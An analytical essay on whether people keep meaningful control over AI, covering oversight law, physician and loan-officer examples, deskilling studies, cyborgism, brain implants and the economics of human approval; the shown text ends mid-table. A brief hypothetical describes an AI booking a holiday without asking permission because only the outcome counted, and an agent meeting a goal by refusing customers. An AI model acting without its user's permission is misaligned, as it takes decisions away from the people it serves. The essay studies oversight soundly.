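In June 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the crash as an example of her term "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure he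 had limited power to prevent, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it.

A person in this position contributes something to the joint system, but she mainly benefits the company that built it, because she gives the public somebody to blame. If her employer keeps her for this reason, it may be true that "a human makes the final decision", but we learn very little from it about who determines the outcome.

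Laws can create such positions by accident. Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use. He found that these policies expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, although the evidence suggests that people are bad at this. He also argued that the requirement makes flawed algorithms seem safe to adopt and lets agencies and vendors avoid accountability. He would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show beforehand that the proposed oversight works.

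Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is more careful than many such rules. It covers "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Organisations that use a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

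This answers part of Green's criticism, because an overseer without the power to reject a decision would not be enough. But the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, and being aware of over-reliance may not prevent it. In the Lahore trial, flawed advice misled even physicians with AI training.

The duties are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law delayed them. Leaseurope, the European leasing industry's federation, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

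### Does responsibility make doctors more accurate?

One argument for making people answer for results is that they will then take more care. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this in an experiment that ended in January 2026. They randomly assigned licensed physicians to four groups and analysed results from 96, with 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could then change the diagnosis.

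One group read that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. A third group had "dynamic" responsibility, in which reminders of who was accountable appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group had no such arrangement.

| Responsibility | Final diagnoses that were right | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
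|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no clear difference. The groups were so small, though, that a gain or loss of 9 points remains possible. Sharing responsibility equally made physicians' confidence a much worse guide to their accuracy. It may also have led to more wrong diagnoses, but that difference could be due to chance. The dynamic reminders raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group.

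Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses about equally often, and their accuracy before the advice did not differ reliably, so the dynamic group was presumably better at choosing when to change. The reminder may have helped only because it prompted people to look again at the right moment, so a message that never mentioned responsibility might work as well. Nobody in the experiment faced a lawsuit or a harmed patient, and Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders over time. Still, the results give reason to doubt that liability alone makes a doctor a good check on an AI.

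### Responsibility without control

Suppose a program drafts benefit decisions, and an official has to approve 400 of them a day. She has a little over a minute for each and cannot see the data the program used. One day she approves a mistaken refusal, and a family cannot pay its rent. It would be unfair to blame her, because she had no realistic way to detect the mistake.

But if she had noticed the mistake and signed anyway, she would deserve blame, even if, unknown to her, the program would have sent the refusal whatever she did. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for an action even when they could not have done otherwise. So a person who cannot affect the result may still be responsible for her part in it. She has a much better excuse if she could not have known anything was wrong.

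Answering for a result can also mean paying for the damage or resigning, and people accept this even when the person or company responsible had less direct control. A manufacturer may owe compensation for a defective product even if it was not careless, and a minister may resign over a mistake by a civil servant she never met. But the manufacturer chose to sell the product and the minister could have changed how her department worked, while the official with 400 decisions a day can only sign or quit.

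Responsibility therefore belongs mainly with whoever can change the program, the workload or the decision to use the program. The physicians who say that an AI cannot take responsibility for a patient may well be right, but that does not mean a doctor must approve every diagnosis. A hospital's directors could answer for a system that they chose, tested and can withdraw. The need for somebody to answer for results is a much stronger reason to keep people in charge of the organisation than to have a person approve every decision.

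### The right to decide badly

A patient who understands her situation may refuse an operation that would save her life, and her doctors have to accept her decision. The argument from authority allows for bad decisions like this, so it cannot show that decisions will be better if people make them. For the same reason, a trial in which doctors make an AI's diagnoses worse does not refute the argument.

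Such a trial does show who bears the consequences of this authority. When the patient refuses the operation, she bears most of them herself, but she also bears them when a doctor overrules a correct AI. If a benefits program made 1,000 mistakes a year and officials' corrections raised that to 1,200, another 200 families would suffer because the officials had the right to decide. The argument for this authority is therefore much stronger for patients than for doctors, and stronger for citizens than for the officials who act in their name. A professional who wants to keep the final decision needs a further reason, such as better results or the patient's wish that the professional decide.

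A right to decide also does not ensure that anyone will respect it. In the holiday example, the AI that was 99 per cent sure booked the trip without asking because only the outcome counted. Its developer could subtract 5 points for acting without permission. Acting would then be worth 93 and asking 94, so the AI would ask, even though its user sometimes gives the wrong answer. But the user would probably never see the penalty, and a company that sells convenience has a reason to set it low.

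## How can one tell whether people direct a system or depend on it?

A bank can give a loan officer the final say on every application without knowing whether she makes any difference. Suppose a program recommends granting or refusing each loan, and the officer follows 990 of the 1,000 recommendations she sees each month. Her manager might conclude that she rubber-stamps them, or that the program is good and she knows it.

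An officer who agrees with the program 99 per cent of the time could be directing it or depending on it. Suppose auditors later re-examine every file. In one bank, they find that the program was wrong on 12 applications. The officer overruled it 10 times, 9 of them rightly, which left 4 errors (12 − 9 + 1). In a second bank, the program was wrong on 60 applications. The officer there also overruled it 10 times, but only once rightly, which left 68 errors (60 − 1 + 9). The program may also have learned from the officer's own past decisions. It would then agree with her because it imitates her, and she might have shaped nearly every result while hardly ever intervening.

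A lower rate would be no more reassuring. The insurance assessor overruled her AI often, and made the results worse.

### Five tests

| Question | How the bank could find out |
|---|---|
| What changes without the person? | Compare her decisions with the program's recommendations |
| What can she still do without the AI? | Give her old applications with no recommendation attached |
| Would a different human wish have produced a different result? | Change the lending policy and run the same applications again |
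| Can she detect a bad result? | Slip wrong recommendations into her queue |
| Can she afford to refuse? | Work out what a refusal costs her, and what leaving would cost the bank |

Removing the officer would change only the ten decisions in which she overruled the program, so auditors can start with those files. Removing the first officer would add eight errors a month, and removing the second would prevent eight. Actually removing an officer for a while might reveal effects the files don't show. For instance, brokers may hold back doubtful applications because they know a person will look at them.

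The bank has to watch the loan officer work without the program to find out what she can do on her own. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after access to an AI. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their scores with the AI overestimated how well they would do without it. The officer might still judge loans well without the program but need an hour for each instead of eight minutes. She would have kept her skill, but the bank would need seven or eight times as many officers to replace the program.

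To test whether people's wishes affect the recommendations, suppose the bank decides that payments missed during a hospital stay should no longer count against an applicant. It enters the new policy and runs last year's applications again. If the recommendations change only for people who were in hospital, the bank's wishes are having an effect. The officer's wishes may still have none, because if only head office can change the policy, head office directs the program.

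Planting errors is the most direct way to test whether the bank's officer can spot a bad result, and the Lahore trial did something similar with doctors. Of 50 planted errors, an attentive officer might catch 40 and an inattentive one 5. The bank also has to count how many correct recommendations she rejects, since an officer who rejected everything would catch all 50. If the bank plants too many errors, she will notice and be more alert than usual.

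Whether the loan officer can overrule the program depends partly on how much time she has. Say she must finish 50 applications in an eight-hour day, and agreeing with the program takes 8 minutes each time. If she always agreed, she would have 80 minutes left. If overruling it takes an extra half hour, because she has to write a justification, she can do so only twice a day, or on 4 per cent of applications. In the second bank the program is wrong on 6 per cent, so even an officer who spotted every error could not correct them all. Similarly, if the bank has dismissed the staff who used to assess loans, it may be unable to cancel the contract, however bad the program becomes.

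A person can direct a system and depend on it at the same time. A conductor needs the orchestra to produce a symphony, but it plays faster when she wants it to, and she can hear a wrong note. A loan officer who could no longer assess applications alone might still be in charge, as long as her wishes changed the results, she could recognise a bad result, and she was in a position to reject it. If she met none of these conditions, she would not be in charge, even if she could still assess applications alone.

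### Meaningful human control

The best-known philosophical account of what it takes to be in charge comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Campaigners and governments widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what this meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that being "in the loop" is not enough for such control. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but has neither the information nor the options to control anything. They proposed two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

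The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that it would have behaved differently if those had been different. Their example of a failure is an image program that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs showed snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A lending program might similarly get good results from postcodes while ignoring what the bank cares about. The bank can test for tracking by changing its lending policy and running the applications again.

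The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume commanders will allow for them, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A bank would have the same gap if the engineers knew the program was unreliable for self-employed applicants but the officer who signed the refusals did not.

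Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, and meeting both does not guarantee good results. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful human control over it and is therefore to blame.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that whose reasons count, which reasons count and how much responsiveness is enough all depend on the context. They set no threshold for responsiveness, so if the program changed its recommendation for 70 of every 100 applicants who had been in hospital, their account would not settle whether it was tracking the bank's reasons. The officer may also want to be fair, her manager may want to lend more, and the regulator may want to avoid defaults. Three years later, *Meaningful human control* (2021) noted that general system properties for putting the two conditions into practice were "yet to be specified".

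AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, add a difficulty. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), an agent can follow someone's immediate reasons perfectly and still fail the more distant ones. For example, a bank's agent told to clear a backlog of applications could do so by refusing everyone whose form was incomplete, even though the bank wanted customers.

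Some researchers are trying to measure control anyway. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they felt with records of how they and a partly automated car behaved. Using both makes sense because people can feel in control when they aren't. But even with a perfect measure of tracking and tracing, we would learn little about dependence. A bank could meet both conditions and still be unable to make loans if the program's supplier went out of business.

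### Keeping a person for emergencies

Organisations often keep a person to take over on the rare occasions when the machine fails. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but has some examples from aircraft, explains why this arrangement tends to erode the skill it relies on. An operator who only watches an automatic process stops practising, so a formerly experienced operator "may now be an inexperienced one". Yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. She overcorrects because she is out of practice, and then cannot tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own last action.

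The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't get that time. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 were in this position when the autopilot disconnected.

Watching for failures is hard in itself, as Fitts had warned. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She saw a deeper problem in asking operators to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable,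 and Bainbridge concluded that they have "an impossible task" if their own judgment was inadequate to begin with.

The loss of skill may take a generation to appear. Most of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had earlier run them by hand, and Bainbridge worried that the plants relied on skills that later operators would never acquire. Similarly, a loan officer with twenty years' experience might assess applications very well without a system's recommendation, while a trainee at the same bank has never assessed one alone. If the bank tested only its senior staff, it would miss the trainee's dependence on the system.

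Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she also wanted training to cover general strategies. The systems that fail least often may therefore need the most spending on training, which she called perhaps the final irony. At the bank, handling one application a day unaided would take the officer an extra 52 minutes and leave her 28, too few for even one refusal. Strauch reused Bainbridge's title for a later article, *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*.

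### Have doctors lost skill?

The most direct evidence that AI can weaken an established professional skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The centres used it on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall plausibly lies between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

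The comparison was not randomised, and other things changed between the two periods. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Poland also suspended its screening programme that January, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists and do almost twice as many of the examinations under study. If the doctors hurried, they would have missed more, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

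The result is harder to interpret because, on days when the AI was on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, less than the doctors had found alone before it arrived. The doctors may have lost so much skill that the AI could not make up for it, but a change in the patients or the workload could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI.

Later studies have not reproduced the fall. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

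| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was reliably worse afterwards. The results make a loss as large as the Polish one unlikely for the experienced doctors, although a smaller one is still possible. The inexperienced doctors gained experience throughout, which could hide a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

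Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may fade once the AI is gone. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) is evidence against this explanation. It covers 4,712 patients at a single centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. Doctors there presumably moved between the two kinds of room for three years, yet unaided detection did not decline. AI may even help beginners, though the evidence is slight. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared only six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better examinations.

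*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. A single study is reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI, but it is weak evidence that AI has made them worse.

### Learning with an AI's help

The evidence is better for people practising a skill, because researchers can randomly assign who gets help. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online a series of fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 11 problems, then lost it without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Among the 585 people analysed, those who had had the AI got 71 per cent of the final problems right, and the others got 77 per cent. An earlier version of the experiment found a much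 larger gap, 57 against 74 per cent, but its exclusion rules had probably left more weak participants in the AI group.

How people used the AI seems to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers scored 65 per cent on the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification scored 76 per cent, about the same as people who had no AI. People chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect who they were, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and wrong answers carried no penalty. The study shows what people lose by skipping practice, and perhaps how quickly they get used to not trying, but it cannot show that years of use erode an established skill.

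Other experiments found different overall effects. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a study by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned a new programming library. Those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz afterwards and were not significantly faster. In a supervised experiment with 211 participants, Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among participants who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no harm after the AI was removed, but its follow-up questions came immediately and were about the same task.

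A bank could apply this to its trainees without much expense by having them form their own view of an application first, then ask the program to explain any disagreement. The bank would have to check that they did so, because the finished decisions might look the same either way.

### Is depending on AI different from depending on a calculator?

People depend on many things without harm. Few could do long division quickly, grow their own food or repair the electricity grid, and most are better off for having spent the time on something else. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) do not count it as disempowerment when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. On their account, losing a skill disempowers someone only if she needed it to see the world accurately, to judge what matters to her or to act on her values.

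This is a strong reply to anyone who treats every lost skill as a loss of control. A driver with GPS still chooses where to go, and she notices if she arrives in the wrong town. It also shows how dependence on AI would differ. GPS does not advise her on where she should want to go. A loan officer who relies on an AI program may never find out that a refusal was wrong, and asking the same program whether its recommendation was sound gives her no separate check. A calculator keeps working after its maker goes bankrupt, but the supplier of an AI service can change the service's behaviour or price for every customer overnight.

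The last of these differences is one of degree, since households cannot easily leave the electricity grid either. The usual response to that dependence is to regulate the supplier and install backup generators in hospitals. None of the differences applies to every use of AI. The newsletter editor who relies on an AI proofreader can read the corrections, reject any she dislikes and go back to a dictionary.

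### Handing over judgement

Some users ask AI what goals they should have. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, replace their moral judgments or take over decisions that depended on their values. Claude sorted the conversations so that no person had to read them.

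Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 per cent of those about software, by far the most common subject. In some of the worst cases, users asked dozens of times what to say to a romantic partner and received complete messages, with instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. They appeared to send these messages almost unchanged. A few later wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they regretted it.

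These figures mostly measure a risk, because a transcript seldom shows what the user valued or did next. Someone who asks for help with a break-up message may know exactly what she wants to say but struggle to put it into words. Claude's ratings were usually within one step of people's, but the scale had only four steps. On the other hand, people who regret a message the following week rarely go back to tell the chatbot. The researchers found signs in about one conversation in 5,500 that a user had acted against her own values, and they regard this as a minimum.

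Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got higher approval than average. Asking people whether they are happy with the AI's help is therefore a poor way to tell whether they still make their own decisions. A better check is for users to write down what they want to say before opening the chat, then compare it with what they sent.

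## Would a closer link between people and AI keep people central?

People who write down what they want to say before opening a chatbot keep their own thinking separate from the AI's. Some researchers and entrepreneurs instead want to join the two more closely, through software that mixes a model's text into a person's thinking or a device that connects the brain to a computer. They hope that people will then keep control of AI, or at least keep up with it.

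### Cyborgism

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Nicholas Kees and a pseudonymous writer, janus, proposed a way of working they called cyborgism. They wanted to speed up AI safety research without building AI that pursues goals by itself. According to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, an introduction to the idea, the person keeps "agency, planning, and goal-formation" and steers the text and ideas that a language model supplies. Supporters preferred base models, which are trained to continue any text but have no further training as assistants. Their output is inventive but soon drifts off topic.

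Janus built Loom, a tool for steering language models. The model writes several continuations of a text, the person picks one, and the model continues from there. If the person chooses among eight continuations each time, each choice conveys 3 bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. After 20 choices, she has picked one path out of 8²⁰, or about a billion billion. Janus reported being able to steer a text anywhere without writing a word. But unless the person types something herself, she can only choose among ideas the model generated.

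Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus argued that the person is in control because she is "the only one steering". They reasoned that a base model has no preferences that pull the text towards a goal, so only hers coordinate the work. Several readers doubted this. One objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the cyborg she has become part of. Kees agreed that answering this "seems critical". The five tests for the loan officer would be a start on answering it. Another reader pointed out that the model also steers, because its own tendencies shape every stretch of text between the person's choices.

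A third reader warned that the barrier between a person's own thoughts and the generated text disappears after long sessions. Janus had experienced this too, and had designed interfaces to encourage it. This complicates the claim about steering, because a person who can't tell which thoughts came from the model will find it hard to notice when the model is leading her.

### When the model can plan

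Cyborgism relied on language models being poor at pursuing goals. The best systems can now plan and carry out long tasks, as the agents that proved theorems in number theory did, so a person who supplies the planning is doing something the AI could do without her. *The Compleat Cybornaut* had already conceded that a person working with a base model might be much less productive than an autonomous agent, because the person becomes a bottleneck.

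Cyborgism can still be a sensible safety rule. A laboratory might decide that people should do the planning even if agents would do it faster, just as some countries require two people to authorise a missile launch. But people would then be central because the laboratory chose to keep them there, and it would have to keep making that choice even as the agents' advantage grew. Each time a person picks a branch, she also creates a record of her judgement, and Kees and janus foresaw that a developer could be tempted to use those records to train an AI to do the picking.

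The usual alternative is to let agents work and have people oversee them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires. The evidence on lost skill is more mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Still, someone who steers a model every few sentences probably gets more practice at judging its work than someone who approves a finished report.

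### The argument from bandwidth

Kees and janus wanted more information to pass between person and model. Elon Musk, who founded Neuralink in 2016, wants to achieve this with brain–computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain and pass them to a computer. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he said that a person communicates less than one bit per second, averaged over a day, while an AI might communicate trillions. He said that talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. He hopes that a faster connection will improve the "symbiosis" of people and AI.

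Musk reached his figure by noting that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces 86,400 tokens (words or parts of words) in a day. A token usually carries more than one bit, so the true figure is probably higher, but it would still be tiny compared with the AI's. *Living Together* (2017) estimates that a person communicates about 100 bits per second and a desktop computer about a billion. It also tentatively estimates that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, which would be 10¹⁶ operations for every bit it communicates, compared with about 10 for the computer.

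These estimates may support Musk less than they seem to. They suggest that people think far more than they can express, but much of that processing presumably goes into seeing, moving and deciding what is worth saying, and the AI may have no use for most of it. Musk himself acknowledged that condensing ideas into a few words may help people work out what matters. He expects faster communication to make people "far more verbose".

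### Do people give AI its purpose?

Musk has also suggested a role for people that has little to do with speed. *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become 'kinda like a hobby'* (Pringle, 2024) quotes him telling a conference in Paris that there is "perhaps still a role for humans in that we give AI meaning". He compared people to the limbic system, which he associates with instincts and feelings. In his comparison, the cortex does the thinking and spends much of its effort keeping the limbic system happy, and AI might do the same for people. In the podcast he called people a possible "source of will, or purpose".

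He hedged both times. The comparison also weakens his case for bandwidth. Hunger conveys little more than "eat", yet it can lead a person to spend an hour planning dinner. If people are to AI as instincts are to the cortex, people can set an AI's aims without keeping pace with its thinking. The comparison also leaves out why the cortex serves the limbic system, which is that they evolved together in one body and both die if it starves. An AI has no such reason to care whether people are happy unless its developers give it one.

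Musk also said in July 2026 that he thought it unlikely people would still be in control in ten years, according to the transcript in *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He said it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people, and that the gap between people and AI would be greater than the gap between chimpanzees and people.

### What the devices can do now

Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, is paralysed from the neck down and used to control a computer with a stick held in his mouth. Since January 2024 he has had electrodes in the part of his brain that controls movement. According to Vance in *The Merge*, they let him move a cursor by thinking about it. In October 2026, Jin reported in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink had trained an AI on 50,000 hours of brain signals and that the cursor now moved faster than healthy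 people can move one.

A month later, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a "pivotal" trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. In *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, Silverman reports over 30 participants so far. The company did not say how many people the new trial would include or how long it would last, and the implant remains experimental.

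Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, is much further from a product. It started in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. It plans to detect brain activity with ultrasound instead of electrodes pushed into brain tissue, helped by proteins that make neurons easier to observe. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, most of this technology does not yet exist in a usable form. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, said the work "will probably take many years". He thinks such a device matters as much as human-level AI, because it would make AI "meaningful to us". Blania's claim, like Altman's objection to automating everything, is about what people's lives will be like.

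### A faster channel and a slower person

Neuralink's results are impressive, but moving a cursor quickly doesn't mean a person has something useful to say. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) separates three quantities: how many signals a device can record, how much information a decoder can extract from them, and how much the person confirms or authorises. The number of recorded signals can grow enormously without the person confirming or authorising much more.

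The loan officer spends eight minutes on an application and then sends one bit, grant or refuse. If entering her decision takes five seconds, a brain implant that sent it instantly would save about 1 per cent of her time. She spends the rest reading and thinking, which a faster link would not speed up.

A fast connection might be more valuable for things that people know but cannot easily put into words. An experienced nurse may sense that something is wrong with a patient without being able to explain why. If a device could pass on what she had noticed, the AI would gain information that only she had. She would then be central as a source of evidence, even if the AI made the decision.

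The AI may also end up writing part of the message. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from "limited and noisy signals". In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines how this might feel in 2027. She looks at a chart and finds its labels confusing. A headband picks up her vague reaction, a model turns it into a clear request to relabel the chart, and the request goes to an AI agent automatically. Later, while making coffee, she briefly thinks about the next day's lunch, and the agent decides to update another chart for it.

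This could be very convenient. But being confused by a label is different from asking someone to change it, and the decoder produces the request by predicting what she would probably say. She might not notice a wrong prediction if it sounded like her. She could confirm each request before it went out, but then the work would have to wait for her again.

Some devices might also send signals into the brain. MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* used a language model as a stand-in for the brain and had a second system alter its internal activity. Changes that suited the task improved performance, but unsuitable ones reduced it by more. A language model is a poor substitute for a brain, and a system that already works well may have more room to get worse than to improve. The simulation is a reason to test implants for this kind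 of harm, but it is weak evidence of how large the harm would be.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a job that they can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents. If *h* is the share of the work that must pass through a person at human speed, and the AI does the rest *s* times faster than a person would, then:

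speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

Suppose a project would take a person 100 hours, and 5 per cent of it has to stay with her.

| AI's speed compared with a person's | AI's part | Person's part | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.5 hours | 5 hours | 14.5 hours | 6.9 times |
| 100 times | 57 minutes | 5 hours | 5.95 hours | 16.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 6 minutes | 5 hours | 5.1 hours | 19.6 times |
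| No limit | 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 20 times |

However fast the AI becomes, the project can never go more than 20 times faster. If the person spends half an hour typing and speaking, an instant brain interface would raise that limit only to about 22 times.

The table also shows why the pressure to remove her grows. Once the AI is 1,000 times faster than she is, making it another ten times faster saves about five minutes, while removing her saves five hours.

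People can get around the limit if the job can grow. A chemist could spend her five hours choosing a direction and have agents run a thousand times as many simulations, rather than finish the same project sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* credits this point to Gustafson's law, a rival rule, and notes that it works for routine tasks. But if the extra simulations keep producing surprises that she has to think about, her share of the work grows too.

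### When waiting is worth the cost

Suppose an AI agent runs a company's computer systems, and each time it waits for a person's approval, the delay costs $20. The agent makes a mistake in one action out of 1,000, and the person catches half of these mistakes. The company pays for 2,000 delays, or $40,000, to prevent one mistake. Waiting makes sense if a typical mistake costs more than that, plus whatever the company loses when the person blocks good actions. Waiting is a waste when the risk is a badly worded email, but it is probably worthwhile before the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records.

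If the company can easily undo an action, the agent can go ahead and the person can check afterwards. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that this may be impossible when agents take consequential, irreversible actions, so those are the best places to make an agent wait. It also notes that oversight is costly and undermines agents' main attraction, that they work on their own.

The threshold rises as AI improves. If the agent made only one mistake in 100,000 actions, a mistake would have to cost $4 million to justify the same delay. A faster agent also loses more work while it waits. For these reasons alone, the company would eventually stop asking about almost everything. It would still have to ask when someone has a right to decide, as a surgeon must ask a patient.

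### Is the AI part of the person?

All these calculations treat the person and the AI as separate. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of his mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. It is always with him, he can consult it easily, and he trusts it automatically. They added, less firmly, that he had consciously accepted the information earlier.

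An AI assistant could meet the first three conditions. If that made it part of its user's mind, it would seem odd to call her dependent on it, since nobody says a person depends on her own memory. The baseline of the human alone would already include the AI, leaving no separate human contribution to measure.

However, automatic trust led to over-reliance in the experiments described earlier. The AI is also unlikely to meet the fourth condition, because it keeps producing conclusions that its user has never considered, while Otto wrote his notebook himself. A supplier can also change an AI model overnight, which doesn't happen to Otto's notebook. If the user could not do the task, judge the result or leave the supplier before, calling the AI part of her does not enable her to do so, and the extended-mind view mostly renames her dependence.

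The view fits some devices much better. Constantin (2026) reports in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* that a man with ALS used a speech implant independently every day for two years and works full time with it. The implant expresses his thoughts without suggesting what they should be. He depends on it to speak, but he can recognise a wrong word because he knows what he meant to say.

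Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, want to extend the idea to AI that helps people reason. They argue that safety should come from designing the person and the AI as one system in which each constrains the other. They recognise the danger of "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement without thinking. But one measure they propose for how closely the two are joined is mutual information, or how much can be learned about one party's decisions from the other's. This would be equally high whether the assistant always obeyed the user or the user always obeyed the assistant.

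The extended-mind view may matter more in law and ethics. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with someone's surroundings could sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. Tearing up Otto's notebook would then be closer to injuring him than to damaging his property. If courts took the same view of an AI that a user thinks with, the supplier might need the user's consent before altering it or cutting off access. The user would still depend on the AI, but the supplier would have less power over the user.

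## Would people stay central if the economy no longer needed their work?

A court could stop a supplier from cutting off the AI that someone thinks with, but it could not make anyone hire that person. Employers mostly pay people to get work done, and they may stop when computing does it more cheaply. Economists disagree about how much paid work would be left for people and whether it would give them any influence.

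### Comparative advantage

In 1817 David Ricardo showed that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Econlib illustrates this with a master and his apprentice. The master is faster at every task, but the apprentice should wind the bobbins because his time has less valuable uses. Economists say he has a comparative advantage in winding.

The same reasoning applies to a person and an AI:

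| One hour of | Reports | Repairs | Reports given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 | 50 | 2 |
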